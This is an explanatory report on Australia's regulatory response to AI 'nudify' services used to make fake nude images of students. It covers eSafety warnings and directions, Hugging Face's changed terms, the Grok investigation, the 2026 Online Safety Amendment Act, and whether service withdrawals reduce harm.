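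The Busselton-Dunsborough Times reported that more than 1,950 Victorian schools had joined the state's Respectful Relationships education programme by the time of the Gladstone Park incident. Yet both of the largest reported cases happened in Victoria. This is weak evidence against such programmes, since nobody knows how many incidents they prevented or whether the boys involved had taken the lessons.

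The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because reporting a student to police doesn't commit anyone to prosecuting him. Police can establish what happened before anyone decides whether he should go to court, get counselling or both. Flynn wants legal consequences alongside work to help young people understand the harm. eSafety lists diversion programmes, counselling, community service and supervised orders as possible responses for under-18s, and advises that education and accountability can work better than "punishment alone". The Bacchus Marsh case, with 50 alleged victims, ended in a caution for one boy.

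A harder objection to going to the police first is that a girl who fears losing control of the matter has a reason to tell nobody. eSafety wants schools to help victims make informed decisions, but it also tells staff to report the incident, and mandatory reporting laws may require them to. Schools can reduce students' fear by explaining, before any incident, what staff must report and which decisions a victim can still make.

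## Enforcement against nudify services

### The steps open to eSafety

eSafety usually begins by contacting a company and asking it to fix the problem. If that fails, the next step depends on the kind of rule involved. Breaking an industry standard can lead directly to a civil penalty, but eSafety can first give a formal warning, which is a written finding that the service has broken the rule. A company that breaks an industry code normally risks a penalty only if it then ignores a direction to comply, a binding order with a deadline. The maximum penalty was A$49.5 million until mid-2026. In July eSafety put it at A$54.6 million, probably because the value of a penalty unit rose with inflation that month.

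eSafety cannot ban a service on its own authority. In a brief for the February Senate hearings, eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), the regulator listed infringement notices, injunctions and enforceable undertakings (promises that a court can enforce) among its other options. It can also ask the Federal Court to order a service out of Australia. For that, the service must have broken a civil penalty provision twice and must pose a significant risk to community safety.

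eSafety allowed a grace period before enforcing the standards, which ended in June 2025. This probably explains why it described them that month as coming into "full effect". It also set up an enforcement taskforce in June, with nudify services among its priorities.

### The first case

On 2 September 2025 eSafety formally warned a UK company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify websites. eSafety had received reports about the sites and then found that Australian school students were using both to make fake nudes of their peers. The company had no adequate safeguards against the creation of child sexual exploitation material and had marketed a schoolgirl theme. eSafety withheld the company's name to avoid promoting the sites.

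The often-repeated figure of 100,000 a month is an uncertain measure of how many Australians used nudify services. In September eSafety described the figure as visitors to two services, and in November as visits to three. SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government* reported it as 100,000 Australians. Because one person can make many visits, the number of people was probably much lower.

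The company withdrew three services from Australia, one more than the warning had covered. eSafety achieved this without going to court. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company* (2025) dates the announcement to 27 November, 12 weeks after the warning. eSafety said at the time that Inman Grant expected the withdrawal to have "a tangible impact" on the number of children harmed.

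By May 2026 the services had reopened in Australia under a new owner, with additional safety measures that included mandatory age checks. Those checks should keep out a 15-year-old who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate, but they won't stop an 18-year-old in Year 12 from uploading a photo of the same classmate. The original breach concerned what the services could produce, and eSafety has not explained whether the reopened versions refuse photos of children. Until it does, their return with age checks is only a partial success.

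### Hugging Face and the models behind the websites

A nudify website can be little more than a web page connected to an image model that someone else built, so action against the website leaves the model available to other operators. eSafety therefore also approached Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models for others to download. According to eSafety, Australians had downloaded models from such platforms and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and of abuse survivors.

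Hugging Face changed its terms of service in response. Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their uploaded models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce these terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek a penalty if the company doesn't.

The new terms act further up the supply chain than a warning to one website, but Hugging Face must enforce them only once it becomes aware of a breach. They also do nothing about copies of models already on people's computers, which can run without any website for eSafety to warn. Running a model at home takes more effort and skill than uploading a photo to a website, so this route probably matters less for a curious student than for a determined offender.

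### The 2026 directions

The last of the age-restricted codes took effect in March 2026 and gave eSafety a second way to act. Soon afterwards it contacted an Argentina-based company whose nudify service was attracting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The company did not reply. In May 2026 eSafety issued the first direction to comply under these codes for a systemic failure, giving the company 14 days to introduce measures to keep children out.

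The company closed that service and two associated ones to Australians. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) dates the announcement to 26 June. The landing pages stayed up, but with blurred content and no way to log in. The company planned to keep the services closed only until they had suitable age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*. In early June, eSafety had also sent a direction to another nudify company, which promised to comply within three weeks.

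These actions account for the total of seven services that eSafety cited in June and July. By October the total was eight, according to The Queenslander, which did not describe the eighth case. eSafety counts services that left Australia together with those that stayed and took steps to comply, although the two outcomes are very different:

| Services | eSafety's action | Latest reported position |
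|---|---|---|
| Three from a UK company | Formal warning, September 2025 | Withdrew by 27 November 2025, then returned under a new owner with age checks and other safeguards |
| Three linked services, one of them the subject of the May direction | Direction to comply, May 2026 | Closed to Australians in June 2026 until they have age checks |
| One from another company | Direction to comply, June 2026 | Promised to comply within three weeks |
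| An eighth service | Not described | Either withdrew or added age limits and stricter standards |

As of the last report, only three of the first seven services were closed to Australians, and those three had said they might come back. When the most popular services leave, smaller ones move up the list, so eSafety's total of "most widely used" services that have left can grow even if overall use does not fall.

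### Fake nudes of adults and the Grok investigation

A nudify service could follow both sets of industry rules and still produce fake nudes of women without their consent. In its Senate brief, eSafety acknowledged that the rules on unlawful material cover the generation and distribution of child sexual exploitation material, but not sexual images of adults. The age-restricted codes limit children's access to explicit images of adults but do not stop a service from generating them. The gap also affects schools, because teachers and some Year 12 students are adults.

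eSafety can still act on particular images of adults and take the people who post them to court, as it did in the A$343,500 case. What the codes and standards don't allow is an order that makes a service stop producing such images of adults.

Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a button for editing images, and users complained that people were using it to undress women and children in photos without consent. In January, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said that reports to eSafety about Grok and sexualised images had doubled since late 2025, but she gave no counts, according to Cyber Daily's *eSafety commissioner suggests action to be taken against Grok* (2026). eSafety assessed the images of adults under its image-based abuse scheme and possible child sexual exploitation material under its scheme for illegal content.

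That month eSafety began investigating whether xAI had complied with the standard for designated internet services. It was already investigating the social media platform X, where users had shared Grok's images. However, the unlawful-material rules limited both investigations to material involving children. If someone used Grok to alter a woman's photo, she could ask eSafety to have the image removed, but her case could not support a finding under the standard that xAI's safeguards were inadequate.

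Canada's privacy commissioner relied on privacy law, which protects adults as well as children. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* that the commissioner found a breach in June 2026 and considered the company's changes insufficient.

### The 2026 Act

In September 2025, the Australian government had promised a broader power over nudify services. In *Taking stand against abusive technology*, Communications Minister Anika Wells objected to technologies "used solely to abuse, humiliate and harm people". The government wanted technology companies to prevent access to such tools without affecting legitimate, consent-based AI services.

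Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act on 25 November 2026. Telecompaper reports that the Act's test for a nudify service is whether it is "predominantly designed or used" to generate fake nudes. This test closely follows the September draft and is easier to meet than one that said "solely". Under section 86B of the draft, eSafety needs reasonable grounds to believe that a service is either predominantly designed or predominantly used for this purpose. An operator therefore can't avoid the test by adding a few harmless features or calling the product a photo editor if most people use it to make fake nudes.

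The test also covers images of adults, so it closes much of the gap for dedicated nudify services. It probably doesn't cover Grok, because fake nudes can be a small share of a general chatbot's output even when it produces a very large number of them.

In the draft, the Australian Government directed the new removal notices at app stores and search engines, not at the nudify services themselves. eSafety could order them to remove an app, links to a service, or advertising for it, normally within 24 hours. Large app stores and search engines are easier to find and have more to lose than an overseas operator who doesn't respond to letters. But a student who already has a website's address can still reach it without a search engine.

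The blocking notices that Telecompaper reported might help here if they apply to internet providers, because they would make a website harder to reach even for someone who knows the address. The fake-nude part of the September draft contained no power to issue blocking notices. The Senate committee's November report on the bill listed removal notices for fake nude material but had no separate entry for blocking notices. Parliament may have added the power late, or "blocking" may describe the removal of apps and search results.

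The draft penalty for ignoring a fake-nude removal notice was 6,000 penalty units. For a company, that would be about A$11 million at mid-2026 values, or a fifth of the maximum for breaching an industry code or standard. An app store or search engine could challenge a notice before the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. This right matters because the draft also let eSafety demand the removal of "information about" a nudify service, which, read literally, could include news reports or research.

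The draft would also let eSafety order a search engine to stop linking to an intimate image, which could help victims. Between July and December 2025, 75% of eSafety's 567 complaint notifications about image-based abuse led to removal. When a pornography site ignores eSafety, removing the image from search results makes it harder to find. But eSafety could use this power only after issuing a formal removal notice for the same image. It has rarely issued these notices, so it may have to issue them more often.

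The draft of the Act scheduled the takedown powers to start the day after royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law, and Telecompaper reported them in force in early December 2026. The Act's wider digital duty of care, which requires companies to find and reduce foreseeable risks on their services, begins about a year later. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reported that people will also be able to sue platforms that breach this duty.

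The penalties for breaching the duty are much larger than those the draft set for takedown notices. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported that the Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, got the maximum raised from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. These objections concern the duty of care much more than the takedown of nudify services, but a full repeal would remove both.

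### Whether withdrawals reduce the harm

Australian traffic to the service that received the May 2026 direction had risen sharply over six months, a period that overlapped with the withdrawal of the three UK services. This is the best available clue that some users of those services may have moved to this one.

The figures suggest that this one service did not replace all of the lost traffic. It had nearly 40,000 Australian visits in March, compared with about 100,000 a month for the services that had left. Even the figure of 50,000 that eSafety gave in June would be only half. But users may also have moved to other services, and traffic to this one may have been growing anyway. eSafety's announcements give Australian traffic before each action but not after, so they cannot show whether total use fell.

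Even a large fall in recorded Australian traffic could overstate the fall in use. A virtual private network (VPN) can get around a block on Australian visitors by making a user appear to be in another country. A student in Melbourne who used one would still be using the service but would no longer be counted in the Australian figures. eSafety's announcements contain no estimate of how often this happens.

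Complaint data also can't show whether the withdrawals reduced incidents. The 55 reports of digitally altered images are from the second half of 2025, and only about five weeks of that period came after the first withdrawal. eSafety was still describing school cases in July 2026 and rising incidents in October, so the withdrawals did not end the problem. They may have slowed it, but nobody knows how many incidents there would have been if the services had stayed.

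A national block can also cost a company little revenue if it has customers around the world, because it can keep selling the same product elsewhere. Experts cited by eSafety estimated that nudify services worldwide were making tens of millions of dollars. The small loss from leaving one country may help explain why two companies withdrew their services without a court case. Because a company can withdraw without changing its product, withdrawal is weak evidence that the product has become safer.

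eSafety can also put pressure on services through app stores. In August 2025 it formally warned the Portuguese owner of OmeTV, a random video-chat app, for failing to prevent adults from contacting children. It then reminded Apple and Google that the industry code for app stores required them to act on an app that had broken Australian law. Both removed OmeTV, and its owner later closed the website to Australians too. The same approach could work for nudify apps, though less well for services that exist only as websites. In June 2026 eSafety was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their obligations on nudify services.

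Inman Grant accepts that users can get around individual barriers. She called age checks "by no means a silver bullet" but argued that regulators should "keep adding friction", including by making it harder for these companies to earn money. Nicola Henry, who studies image-based abuse at RMIT University, similarly writes in *Australia set to ban 'nudify' apps. How will it work?* that a ban is an important step but will not stop the harm alone.

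The case for making nudify services harder to access is strongest for students who act on impulse. A student who wants to make a joke or is curious about the technology may give up when the first website is closed and the next requires proof of age. A student determined to humiliate a particular girl has more reason to keep looking. eSafety has not shown how many students belong to each group, but barriers can prevent some of the harm without stopping everyone.

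In July 2026 eSafety warned that social media, messaging and search companies were increasingly building AI tools into their products. If a student can use one of those tools to make a fake nude image of a classmate, closing a dedicated nudify website makes little difference, and the new takedown test probably won't apply. The main new legal pressure on those companies will come from the duty of care, which is not due to begin until late 2027.
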